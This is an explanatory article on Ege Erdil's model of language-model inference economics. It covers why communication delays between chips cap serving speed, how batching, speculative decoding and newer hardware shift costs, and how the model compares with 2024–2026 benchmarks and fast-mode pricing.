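# Ege Erdil's inference economics and the limits on fast AI thinking

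## What makes a language model fast or cheap to run?

Ege Erdil works on AI forecasting and the economics of AI, and was a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, until 2025. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, June 2025) examines how quickly a provider can generate text with a language model, and how much more the text costs at higher speeds. Its main finding is that when a model has only a short text to work from, communication delays between chips limit its speed more than arithmetic or memory does. These delays grow as more chips share the work, so each model has a maximum speed on given hardware that more spending cannot raise.

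The paper carries Epoch AI's name, but Erdil had already co-founded a startup by the time it came out. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) had announced the company that April in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, with the aim of fully automating the economy. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training AI models and sells them to the leading labs. Erdil expects full automation later than some others in the field, with a median date of 2040 according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The 2025 inference paper is a work of engineering economics and contains no such forecasts.

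Inference speed matters more than it did a few years ago. Back then, as Epoch AI noted when announcing the paper, people considered a model fast enough if it kept up with a human reader. That standard made sense for a chatbot, but it makes little sense for an agent, a model that repeatedly takes an action, looks at the result and decides what to do next, because nobody reads most of what an agent writes and its user is waiting for it to finish.

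### Tokens and forward passes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, the chip runs a forward pass, in which it works through the model's layers in order. It multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

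A language model takes longer to write an answer than to read a prompt of the same length. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process them side by side. An answer of 1,000 tokens normally takes 1,000 passes through the model, one after another, because the chip can't start on the 500th token until it has the 499th.

Token latency is the time between one token and the next. Its inverse is serial speed, the number of tokens per second generated for a single request. Throughput is the number of tokens per second across all requests, so it can be much higher than serial speed. For example, a provider that serves 300 people at 50 tokens per second each has a throughput of 15,000 tokens per second, but each person still waits 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer. Serial speed determines how long a customer waits, while throughput determines what each token costs,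 because a chip's hourly rent is the same however many tokens it produces.

### One chip

Erdil starts from the simplest case, a single chip that holds the whole model. The model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. The context is short, so the chip spends almost no time rereading its stored data about earlier tokens (the KV cache). The chip therefore spends nearly all of a forward pass reading the parameters from memory and doing the arithmetic.

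Take a model with N parameters of p bytes each, on a chip that can read B bytes per second from its memory. Reading them all takes pN/B seconds. For the arithmetic, each parameter goes into one multiplication and one addition per request, which makes 2N operations. If the chip handles b requests together in one pass (b is the batch size) and performs C operations per second, the arithmetic takes 2Nb/C seconds. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower job sets the pace:

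token latency = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

The batch size appears only in the arithmetic term. The chip reads the parameters once per pass, for one request or for 300, and all the requests in the batch share that reading. Dividing by b gives the chip time that each token uses up, and so its cost:

chip time per token = the larger of pN/(bB) and 2N/C

A bigger batch therefore spreads the cost of reading over more tokens, until the arithmetic becomes the slower job. From there on a bigger batch saves nothing. The turning point comes where the two times are equal, pN/B = 2Nb/C. N cancels, which leaves the best batch size:

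b* = pC/2B

Meta's small model Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to 10^15 operations per second at that precision and reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory. Erdil assumes the chip rents for $2 an hour. Reading the model once takes about 4.8 milliseconds, which allows 206 tokens per second. The arithmetic for a single request takes 0.016 milliseconds, so with only one request, the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. The best batch size is about 303 requests.

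| Batch size | Token latency | Serial speed (tokens/s) | Throughput (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 206 | 206 | $2.70 |
| 30 | 4.8 ms | 206 | about 6,200 | $0.09 |
| 303 | 4.8 ms | 206 | about 62,500 | $0.009 |
| 606 | 9.7 ms | 103 | about 62,500 | $0.009 |

Increasing the batch from one request to 303 cuts the cost from $2.70 per million tokens to under a cent, without slowing any of the answers. Doubling the batch again halves the speed of every answer and does not reduce the cost per token, so a provider with 606 requests is better off renting a second chip and splitting the requests between the two. The only good reason to run below b* is a shortage of customers. A model serving 30 requests at a time costs ten times as much per token as the same model serving 300.

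These figures are ideal, and more realistic assumptions would change the numbers but not the overall pattern. In the fuller version of the model, Erdil assumes that a chip sustains about 70% of its peak arithmetic rate and 75% of its peak memory bandwidth. The example then comes to about 155 tokens per second and 1.3 cents per million tokens, at a batch size near 283. The cost covers only chip rental, with no margin for the provider and no idle hours.

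The model's size, N, cancels out of the formula for the best batch size, so the best batch size is the same for large and small models. Latency and cost both rise in proportion to size. If a model filled all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory, reading its weights once would alone take about 24 milliseconds per token, which limits speed to about 41 tokens per second.

The table shows no tradeoff between speed and cost on a single chip, even though inference economics is supposed to be about that tradeoff. Shrinking the batch below b* raises the cost but leaves latency unchanged, at the time it takes to read the parameters. A customer who offered ten times the price therefore couldn't get a faster answer. With a given model and type of chip, the provider has to spread the model over several chips to read the parameters faster.

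### Many chips

If eight chips each hold an eighth of the model, each reads its share in an eighth of the time one chip would take to read the whole model. Eight chips cost eight times as much per second, but if they could also exchange results instantly and without limit, they would finish the pass in an eighth of the time, so the cost per token would not change. Llama 3 8B would then run at 1,650 tokens per second for the same $0.009 per million tokens.

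Simple estimates of speed stop being useful on real chips, which have to send one another partial results in every layer. Erdil gives the example of a provider that runs Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a machine with eight H100s. It reaches 70 tokens per second at 15% utilization, meaning that the chips do arithmetic at 15% of their maximum rate. An estimate based only on memory and arithmetic gives about 189 tokens per second at full utilization. Because that estimate leaves out communication, the provider can't tell how much of the gap is due to bad engineering and how much is unavoidable. Programmers who write code for a single chip can check it against a "roofline", the best performance that the chip's arithmetic and memory rates permit. Erdil found no public equivalent for serving a whole language model, though the labs probably have their own.

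The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made an earlier attempt at the theory in 2022, when he worked out how fast a forward pass could run, taking into account the data that chips send each other. He found that a provider willing to let utilization fall by a factor of k could raise speed by a factor of k².

The reasoning rests on how a matrix multiplication divides up. Nearly all the work in a forward pass consists of multiplying large tables of parameters by the numbers that stand for the text. Cut such a table into square blocks, m numbers on a side, and give each chip one block. For a batch of b requests, the chip's workload looks like this:

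- It reads its block of parameters from memory, which is m × m numbers.
- It receives inputs and sends out results, each of them m × b numbers.
- It does arithmetic in proportion to m × m × b.

If both m and b are halved, the parameters to read fall to a quarter, as do the inputs and results. The arithmetic falls to an eighth, because it scales with the product of three dimensions while the data scales with the product of two. If reading, communication and arithmetic took about equally long before, reading and communication now take a quarter of that time and arithmetic takes an eighth. The multiplication takes as long as its slowest part, so it is four times faster. The arithmetic units are idle for half of the new running time, so utilization halves.

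Halving the side of each block quadruples the number of blocks, and halving the batch size doubles the number of chip groups needed to serve the same number of requests. Together, these changes require eight times as many chips. Generation is four times as fast, so each chip is busy for a quarter as long. Each token therefore uses twice the chip time and costs twice as much. More generally, dividing the block side and batch size by k multiplies the number of chips by k³, the speed by k² and the cost per token by k.

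Shrinking the batch was pure waste on one chip, but with the model split across several it reduces communication between them. If the provider halved each block's height and width without shrinking the batch, each chip would have a quarter as many parameters to read but half as many inputs and results to communicate, and communication would soon limit the speed.

Steinhardt's figures for the A100, the chip that preceded the H100, illustrate the rule. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, read 1.5 terabytes per second from memory and transfer 400 gigabytes per second over the network. The table applies these figures to one multiplication by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of parameters, for a total of 256 requests.

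| Block side | Batch size | Chips | Time | Utilization | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 256 | 4 | 7.0 µs | 98% | 1 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 32 | 1.75 µs | 49% | 2 |
| 512 | 64 | 256 | 0.44 µs | 25% | 4 |

The formula allows speeds beyond those in the table. Steinhardt estimated that a well-connected cluster of A100s could run a full forward pass of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, in about 0.7 milliseconds, or roughly 1,400 tokens per second, even without pushing utilization very low. If the rule held without limit, starting from 206 tokens per second on one chip, doubling the cost three times would take Llama 3 8B to about 13,000 tokens per second, at seven cents per million tokens.

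Steinhardt said that latency, the fixed delay before any data arrives, would eventually end these gains, but left it out of the tradeoff between speed and utilization. That simplification is already doubtful in the last row of the table, because 0.44 microseconds is less than the one or two microseconds of delay Steinhardt expected from memory and network. Steinhardt also assumed that a well-designed cluster can route data between distant machines without creating a new bottleneck.

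Still, many customers would accept double the cost for four times the speed, and would make that trade repeatedly if they could. If the trade is really available, Erdil asks, "why are LLMs typically not served at much faster speeds?"

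## What stops a model from being run ever faster?

Erdil argues that speed is limited because chips sharing a model have to wait for one another several times in every layer. Beyond a certain number of chips, adding another increases the waiting time by more than it reduces the time spent reading the model's weights from memory.

### The best number of chips

When a provider cuts a matrix of parameters into blocks and gives each chip in a grid one block, each chip can compute only a partial sum. The chips along one side of the grid must add their partial sums together before the next calculation can start. Engineers call this step an all-reduce, and it leaves each of those chips with the total.

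An ordinary layer needs four all-reduces because it contains four matrix multiplications that each depend on the one before. Two of the multiplications belong to attention, the part of the layer that draws on earlier tokens, and two to the feedforward block, which processes each token separately. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it performs 320 all-reduces, one after another, for every token.

Suppose the chips pass their results around a ring, and each hop from a chip to its neighbour takes a time t_hop. With R chips in the ring, adding up the total takes (R − 1)t_hop, and sending it back around takes the same time again. The ring doesn't include every chip that runs the model. If sixteen chips hold a matrix as a four-by-four grid of blocks, for example, each sum involves only four chips. In general, if G chips run the model, about √G take part in each all-reduce.

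Large instances use a grid because it reduces traffic. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, compared ways of slicing the matrices in Google's PaLM models. If the provider slices them in only one direction, the time spent moving data stays about the same however many chips there are. Slicing in both directions makes that time fall with the square root of the number of chips, and is the better method above about 16 chips.

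Two quantities now set the speed. M is the time one chip would need to read all the parameters, pN/B in the notation used for a single chip. H is the number of layers, times the all-reduces per layer, times t_hop. If the provider uses the best batch size, b*, and the network can carry unlimited data, then:

token latency = 2H(√G − 1) + M/G

The first term is waiting and grows with the number of chips. The second is reading and shrinks. Erdil sets t_hop at 1 microsecond, based on figures from Nvidia. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, M is 42 milliseconds and H is 0.32 milliseconds, which gives these results:

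| Chips | Reading parameters | Waiting for all-reduces | Serial speed (tokens/s) | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 | 24 | 1 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.7 ms | 1.9 ms | 219 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 194 | 7.8 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 102 | 59 |

The first row is hypothetical because the model's 140 gigabytes don't fit on one H100. Speed peaks at 234 tokens per second with 26 chips. Using 256 chips costs 59 times the minimum and gives slower answers than using eight.

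The bottom rows are somewhat too pessimistic. With many chips, a provider would connect them in a tree instead of a ring, so the delay would grow with the logarithm of the number of chips. The peak speed would be higher and would come at a larger instance size. Speed would still peak, because the delay keeps growing while the reading time that more chips could save approaches zero.

Setting the derivative of the latency with respect to G to zero gives the best instance size for any dense model, and putting that back into the formula gives the lowest latency:

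best G = (M/H)^(2/3)

lowest latency = 3 · H^(2/3) · M^(1/3) − 2H

For large models the last term is small, which leaves a convenient approximation:

lowest latency ≈ 3 · (layers × all-reduces per layer × t_hop)^(2/3) · (pN/B)^(1/3)

For Llama 3 8B, the exact formula gives a maximum of 966 tokens per second on 11 chips, far below the roughly 13,000 that Steinhardt's k² rule would allow. For the largest version of PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, the maximum is 86 tokens per second on 79 chips.

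### What makes a model slow

Doubling memory bandwidth cuts latency by only about 20%, because latency falls with the cube root of bandwidth. Storing each parameter in half as many bits has the same effect. Halving the delay per hop cuts latency by 37%. Memory bandwidth usually limits speed for people who run models on a single chip at home, but Erdil concludes that delay matters more for a provider with many chips.

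Depth also affects latency more than width does. Width is the length of the lists of numbers that pass between layers, and a model's parameter count is roughly proportional to its number of layers times the square of its width. Substituting this into the approximation makes latency proportional to the number of layers times width^(2/3). Doubling the number of layers therefore doubles latency, which halves the top speed, while doubling the width raises latency by only 59%, even though it makes the model four times as large.

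Developers can also rearrange the layer. PaLM runs the attention and feedforward parts in parallel instead of in sequence, which can reduce the all-reduces per layer from four to two. By the formula, this change alone would make a large model almost 1.6 times as fast.

Erdil needs to know how depth grows with model size to work out how size affects top speed. In the dense models that DeepMind trained for its Chinchilla study, the number of layers grew roughly as the fourth root of the parameter count, N. H^(2/3) then grows as N^(1/6) and M^(1/3) as N^(1/3), so latency grows as √N and top speed falls as 1/√N. A dense model four times as large has half the top speed. This rule depends on developers keeping to those proportions, and a lab that wanted a fast large model could build a wide, shallow one.

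### Why high speed costs so much in practice

In the simple model, a token generated at top speed costs only about three times the minimum. This is because, at the best instance size, the chips spend about twice as long waiting as reading, so they do useful work about a third of the time. For Llama 3 70B, the exact cost is 2.6 times the minimum, as in the table. Customers would have no reason to pay more, since more money could not buy more speed.

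Real tradeoffs between speed and cost cover a much wider range, and Erdil attributes the difference to the assumption of unlimited network bandwidth. Each request sends its own partial results, so network traffic grows in proportion to the batch. On a machine with eight H100s, a batch of 100 requests per chip can add about 16 microseconds to every all-reduce in a model of width 10,000. With 320 all-reduces, this adds about 5 milliseconds per token, more than the total latency at the peak in the table. A provider that wants high speed has to shrink the batch well below b*, so fewer customers share the cost of reading the parameters.

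The full version of Erdil's model includes network bandwidth and replaces the 1-microsecond hop with delays from the code of Nvidia's own communication library. An all-reduce there takes:

- 6.8 microseconds to begin with, however few chips take part
- 1.2 microseconds for each additional chip in the same machine
- 10 microseconds each time the number of machines doubles

Starting each calculation on the chip takes about another 4 microseconds. For Llama 3 70B, the two fixed delays add up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would limit it to under 300 tokens per second even if reading the parameters took no time. With 8-bit parameters, the simple formula gives a limit of a little over 300 tokens per second. Erdil's full model gives 152, on 24 chips.

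Some of these delays were already out of date by 2026. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) timed all-reduces on a machine with eight H200s, the successors to the H100. The best standard method took 5.1 microseconds for a small message, while the formula from Nvidia's library gives about 15. Erdil had allowed that providers might be using better communication software than his paper assumes.

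The same experiments confirm that communication is a large part of the problem, but not all of it. Going from one chip to eight cut the time per token for Llama 3.1 8B from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds, while perfect scaling would have cut it to 0.34. When Taneja and colleagues removed the all-reduces, which ruins the output but shows how long they take, the model ran 43% faster. That still leaves about 1 millisecond per token, so for a model this small, other overheads on the chips take more time than communication does. Their software had already eliminated most of the delay from starting calculations by fusing the whole forward pass into a single program.

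### Models made of experts

Most large models are now mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. Each feedforward block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. The arithmetic per token depends on the smaller number, but how much must be read from memory depends on the batch, because different requests use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random, a single request reads 3% of the experts, a batch of 32 reads about 64%, and a batch of 100 reads 96%. Small batches are therefore faster than in a dense model, but the provider needs a larger batch to reach the lowest cost.

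Experts also change how chips share the work. With expert parallelism, each chip holds whole experts, and the system sends each token only to the chips whose experts it needs. Once there are more chips than active experts, adding chips barely increases traffic. Reiner Pope, who led the PaLM study and now runs the chip startup MatX, told Patel that experts have become so small that splitting them across chips is no longer worthwhile. The √G argument applies less directly to such models, although every layer still has to send tokens out and collect the results.

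For these models, speed depends heavily on the size of the machine. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculated an ideal speed limit from network bandwidth alone, with each chip holding one expert and processing 32 tokens at a time. The limit was 67 tokens per second over an ordinary InfiniBand network between machines. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips in one rack, has 18 times the bandwidth and would raise the limit to about 1,200. Nobody had tested that figure, and the calculation leaves out fixed delays. Still, it shows that bandwidth can be a tighter limit than delay when a provider runs large batches on a slow network.

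Bigger racks also speed up reading from memory. All the chips in a rack can read their shares of a layer at the same time, so going from eight chips to 72 multiplied the memory bandwidth by about nine. Pope told Patel that the bandwidth of each chip grows by a factor of only 1.5 to 2 per generation.

### Long contexts

In long contexts, rereading the KV cache for every new token becomes the slowest step. A bigger batch doesn't help, because every request has its own cache.

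Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. Its cache takes up about 360 kilobytes for each token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, roughly the length of a novel, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache to produce each new token. The parameters take up 244 gigabytes, but the chips read them once for the whole batch, so at batch sizes above seven the caches take longer to read than the parameters. Generating a million tokens means reading 36 million gigabytes of cache. At 3.3 terabytes per second and $2 per hour, that costs $6.06 in chip time before any other expense. Spreading the cache over more chips makes the reading faster but not cheaper.

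DeepSeek-V3 stores much less. A standard model keeps separate data for its many attention heads, which each pick out something different in the text, though groups of heads often share some of this data. DeepSeek-V3 keeps one short list of numbers per layer for all the heads. Erdil puts its cache at about 60 kilobytes per token of context, and DeepSeek's own figure is 70, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. By the same arithmetic as for Mistral Large 2, reading the cache would cost $1.00 to $1.20 per million tokens at 100,000 tokens of context, and nearly $9 for the Llama model. However, working with the shared list takes about four times as much arithmetic. Erdil finds that this arithmetic often becomes the bottleneck in DeepSeek-V3 and similar models at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

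These figures also describe an older generation of models. Epoch AI notes that some newer ones replace full attention with sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the context. Others use a sliding window, so each layer attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens and its work per token stays roughly constant as the text grows. But for models with conventional attention, memory bandwidth matters more than delay once the context is long.

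### Delays and the speed of light

Zhao and colleagues found that sending 64 bytes between two chips in the same machine took 3.3 microseconds. Light travels about a kilometre in that time, and the chips in one machine are usually within a metre or so of each other. Almost all of the delay therefore comes from hardware and software, and engineers can reduce it.

Taneja and colleagues sped up the all-reduce without new hardware. On their eight chips it took 5.1 microseconds, including 3.2 for barriers, where the chips wait to confirm that the others are ready or have finished. Their method lets each chip fetch data immediately, then check that it was valid and retry if it wasn't. It also alternates between two areas of memory, so no chip has to wait before overwriting old data, and does the addition in the network switch. These changes cut the all-reduce to 2.4 microseconds and made Llama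 3.1 8B run 18.6% faster.

Hardware designers have had little reason to work on this until recently. Datacentre networks were developed mainly for training, which sends large messages and needs bandwidth, whereas generating text requires many small messages. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) suggests networks with fewer hops, switches that add up results on the way, and chips that have their arithmetic units close to the network connection and store small incoming messages without sending them to main memory.

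Estimates of a model's top speed depend on the assumed communication delay. In *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia used a method similar to Erdil's but assumed that an entire all-reduce among up to 128 chips takes 1.5 microseconds, based on delays that other fast chips had demonstrated. They also assumed three all-reduces per layer instead of four. Under these assumptions, Llama 3 70B spends 0.36 milliseconds per token waiting, compared with 2.6 at the top speed in Erdil's simple model, and reaches about 2,100 tokens per second on 128 chips. This is nine times Erdil's top speed for the same model, mostly because the assumed delays are shorter. Both studies find that faster memory is of little use without faster communication. Davies and colleagues conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

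Erdil doesn't calculate the effect of shorter delays, but the approximation implies that cutting the time per hop to a tenth would raise top speed by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. For Llama 3 70B, the exact formula gives a slightly smaller gain, to about 1,000 tokens per second on 120 chips. The fixed delays in the full model would also have to shrink, or they would cancel most of that gain. A tenfold increase in memory bandwidth alone would raise top speed by a factor of only about 2.2.

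## Do the predictions match measured speeds and prices?

Erdil applied the full model to five well-known language models running on H100s, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour and short contexts. The top speeds in the table are for chips serving one request at a time, regardless of cost. The efficient setups are the ones Erdil expects competing providers to choose.

| Model | Top speed (tokens/s) | Chips at top speed | Efficient speed (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens | Chips in efficient setup | Batch size |
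|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 215 | 14 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (16-bit) | 199 | 125 | 128 | $0.54 | 23 | 197 |
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 189 | 24 | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 122 | 48 | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| GPT-4 (16-bit) | 106 | 460 | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 |

DeepSeek-V3 is almost ten times the size of Llama 3 70B, but it has the highest top speed because it uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. The GPT-4 row is the least certain because Erdil had to rely on an unofficial description of its architecture.

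To pick the efficient setups, Erdil assumed that the value of a token to customers is proportional to speed^α, so providers end up at the point where speed^α divided by price is highest. Customers care only about price if α is 0, and will pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed if α is 3. Erdil found that an α of about 3 matched what providers offered in 2024, but the caption to the efficient setups gives 4, which would mean paying up to sixteen times as much. The efficient speeds therefore depend on a number that Erdil chose to match the market and used inconsistently, though the top speeds don't depend on α.

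### Drafting several tokens at once

All the figures in the table assume speculative decoding, a way around the rule that each token needs its own pass through the large model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together:

1. The small model writes a few tokens, say five, one after another. The software records the probability q that the small model gave to each.
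2. The large model processes all five in a single forward pass and gives its own probability p for each. With small batches this takes little longer than a pass for one token, because the chips spend most of the time reading parameters and waiting.
3. The software goes through the draft in order. It accepts a token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least as large as q.
4. At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft. It picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the small one, in proportion to the difference.
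5. The small model starts a new draft from there.

The accept-and-replace rule makes every possible text exactly as likely as if the large model had generated it alone, so output quality stays the same.

If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small model drafts n tokens at a time, each round yields (1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a) tokens on average. With 80% acceptance and five drafted tokens, that is about 3.4 tokens. If a pass takes 20 milliseconds in the large model and 2 in the small one, a round takes 30 milliseconds, or about 8.9 per token, compared with 20 for the large model alone. Longer drafts can't raise the average above 1/(1 − a), which is five tokens per round at 80% acceptance and ten at 90%. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models.

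With speculative decoding at an 80% acceptance rate, the efficient speed of Llama 3.1 405B rises from 35 to 71 tokens per second, and its cost rises from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens. Llama 3 70B rises from 69 to 95 tokens per second at about the same cost. The gain is smaller at top speed, where Llama 3 70B rises from 152 to 189 tokens per second, probably because communication in each layer also delays the small draft model.

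Quantization (storing the parameters in fewer bits) has a smaller effect on speed. Without speculative decoding and with α at 4, Llama 3 70B runs at 83 tokens per second with 16-bit parameters, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit. The corresponding costs are $0.70, $0.37 and $0.23 per million tokens.

### Erdil's own checks

The oldest measurements come from Google's PaLM study, where the best latencies were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. If latency grows with the square root of model size, scaling up from the smallest model's 4 milliseconds gives 11 and 33 for the other two, so the rule fits well.

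Erdil also used 2024 data from Artificial Analysis, a site that tests the speed and price of AI providers. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150. Given the smaller model's speed, the square-root rule predicts 135 tokens per second for the larger one. The simple latency formula gives a maximum of 966 for the 8B model and 234 for the 70B model, so the provider reached 41% and 64% of those speeds.

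The full model matched the observations less well. It predicted that Llama 3 70B could not be served at 150 tokens per second for the observed price of 90 cents per million tokens, even with 8-bit parameters. The model fit this observation only when Erdil assumed that the provider used speculative decoding. The assumption was reasonable, but Erdil inferred it from the mismatch and did not confirm it. Better communication software could also have explained the gap.

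Chips from the startup Groq offer a test of the claim that memory bandwidth matters little. They keep parameters in fast on-chip memory and read 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times as much as an H100. Groq was generally only two to three times as fast as the best provider using Nvidia chips, and the formula predicts a factor of 2.9, the cube root of 24. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the chips also differ in other ways. A Groq chip holds only 230 megabytes, so Llama 3 70B needs about 600 of them at 16 bits, and they communicate differently from Nvidia's.

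### Throughput and cost on newer chips

InferenceX, a public benchmark from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, measures throughput at many speeds per user, and so produces the kind of curve that Erdil calculated. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, report results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. (This is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Reiner Pope.)

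Nvidia sells its Blackwell chip both in servers of eight and in racks of 72. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as the same chip in a server. At 130 tokens per second, the rack had almost no advantage and its tokens cost more. One reason is that the small batches needed for high speed fit on eight chips.

A more telling comparison is with the newer B300 generation, where the benchmark spread the work over several eight-chip servers, connected by a network with about a ninth of the bandwidth of the rack's internal links. At high speeds, the servers did as well as the rack. Patel and colleagues explain that the work at those speeds is "latency-bound, not bandwidth-bound", which was Erdil's main finding for the H100.

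The curves are also far steeper than Steinhardt's rule predicts, because the rule leaves out fixed delays. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), going from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each chip's throughput from about 5,900 to 200. Tokens therefore cost about 30 times as much at ten times the speed, while Steinhardt's rule predicts little more than three times as much.

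Erdil's cost estimates match measurements less well. Patel and colleagues put the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 on H200s at up to $2.96 per million output tokens, at 35 tokens per second. Erdil estimates that an efficient setup for the same architecture costs $1.10 per million at 116 tokens per second, on the older H100. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark used 8,000-token prompts, while Erdil's figure is for short contexts. Even so, his model looks more like a limit on what a provider could achieve than a forecast of typical costs.

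Erdil also found that each new generation of Nvidia chips, up to the H100, had raised speed at a given cost by about 25%, and left open whether this would continue. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell chips produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 generation at 40 tokens per second per user, and up to 65 times as many at 116. The 65-fold gain is so large partly because 116 tokens per second is close to the older chip's limit, where its costs rise steeply, but even the 9.7-fold gain is far more than the old trend implies. Blackwell changed several of the model's inputs at once, with more memory bandwidth, 4-bit arithmetic and up to 72 chips on fast links.

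Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, tested the part of the theory that deals with batching. The experiments sent requests to three models at different rates, on one or two H100s. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a single chip that rents for $6.98 an hour:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Time per token (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 7.0 ms |
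| 10 | $0.79 | 12.3 ms |
| 25 | $0.37 | 37.8 ms |
| 100 | $0.31 | 76.1 ms |

Across all the configurations, tokens cost 17.5 to 36 times as much at one request per second as at full load, which confirms that small batches are expensive. The speed at low load, 7 milliseconds per token or 143 tokens per second, is also close to the figure of about 155 tokens per second that Erdil's model gives for a language model of this size on one chip.

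The time per token doesn't fit the simple theory, in which a bigger batch doesn't slow answers until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In Patil's tests, answers slowed well before the chip reached full load. A likely cause is that the chip keeps interrupting its answers to process new prompts, which is why large providers now often use separate chips for the two jobs. Processing prompts also reduces throughput. At full load the chip produced 6,238 tokens per second while processing twice as many prompt tokens, for a total of about 19,000 per second, compared with the roughly 43,000 that Erdil's assumptions imply. These results don't test the claim about communication delay, which barely matters with one or two chips.

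### Faster software on ordinary chips

In August 2026 SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, software that makes Nvidia chips answer a single request as fast as possible. Like the software that Taneja and colleagues used, it fuses the whole forward pass into a single program, which avoids the delay of starting thousands of small ones. TileRT also overlaps calculation, memory reads and communication.

The test used GLM-5, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, on eight B200s. With 1,000-token prompts, TileRT reached 494 tokens per second at 8-bit precision. The best results with conventional software were 136 at 8-bit and 256 at 4-bit. With 8,000-token prompts, TileRT reached 340, while the best conventional result was 181, on a 72-chip rack.

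These results support Erdil's account of what limits speed. SemiAnalysis calculates that if memory bandwidth were the only limit, the maximum speed would be 3,047 tokens per second with 4-bit parameters, which implies about 1,500 at the 8-bit precision TileRT used. Even TileRT reached only a third of that, and SemiAnalysis says delays are why GPUs fall short of their bandwidth limit.

But the results also show that real systems can exceed the speed limits Erdil calculated. A B200 reads memory about 2.4 times as fast as an H100, which by the cube-root rule should raise the 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 to about 290. GLM-5 uses slightly more parameters per token, so its limit should be a little lower. TileRT ran it about 70% faster than that estimate by removing delays that Erdil had treated as fixed and overlapping steps he assumed had to run in sequence. However, this setup uses eight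 chips to serve only one customer at a time. The AI companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already use TileRT for their premium services.

Better drafting is another way to exceed the predicted limit. Together AI's *AdapTive-LeArning Speculator System (ATLAS)* keeps training its drafting model on the requests it receives. The company reports 500 tokens per second on DeepSeek-V3.1, four times the speed without it. The starting speed of about 125 tokens per second is well below Erdil's limit of 215 for a model of this design, but the final speed is more than double that limit. Newer chips may account for some of the difference, but by the formula above, a fourfold gain also requires an acceptance rate of at least 75%, even if drafting takes no time.

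### What customers pay for speed

Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs some Claude models up to 2.5 times as fast, at a higher price. Anthropic's developer documentation says that it is the same model with a faster inference configuration, and that the gain is mainly in how fast the answer appears once it has begun. No special hardware is necessary. Patel and colleagues estimate that speeding up DeepSeek-R1 on B200s by the same factor, from 50 to 125 tokens per second, raises the cost about sevenfold, from about $0.56 to $4 per million output tokens.

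The first fast-mode price was in line with this. Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost $150 per million output tokens, against the standard $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic cut the fast price to $50. The standard price stayed at $25, according to the company announcement quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. The fast price fell from six times the standard price to twice the standard price, for the same gain in speed. By November 2026, fast mode cost $40 on Opus 5.5 and $80 on Fable 5.2.

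Twice the price for 2.5 times the speed is a much better deal than the B200 curve suggests. Anthropic may have found cheaper ways to run models fast, or it may accept a smaller margin on fast mode, but we can't tell which from prices alone.

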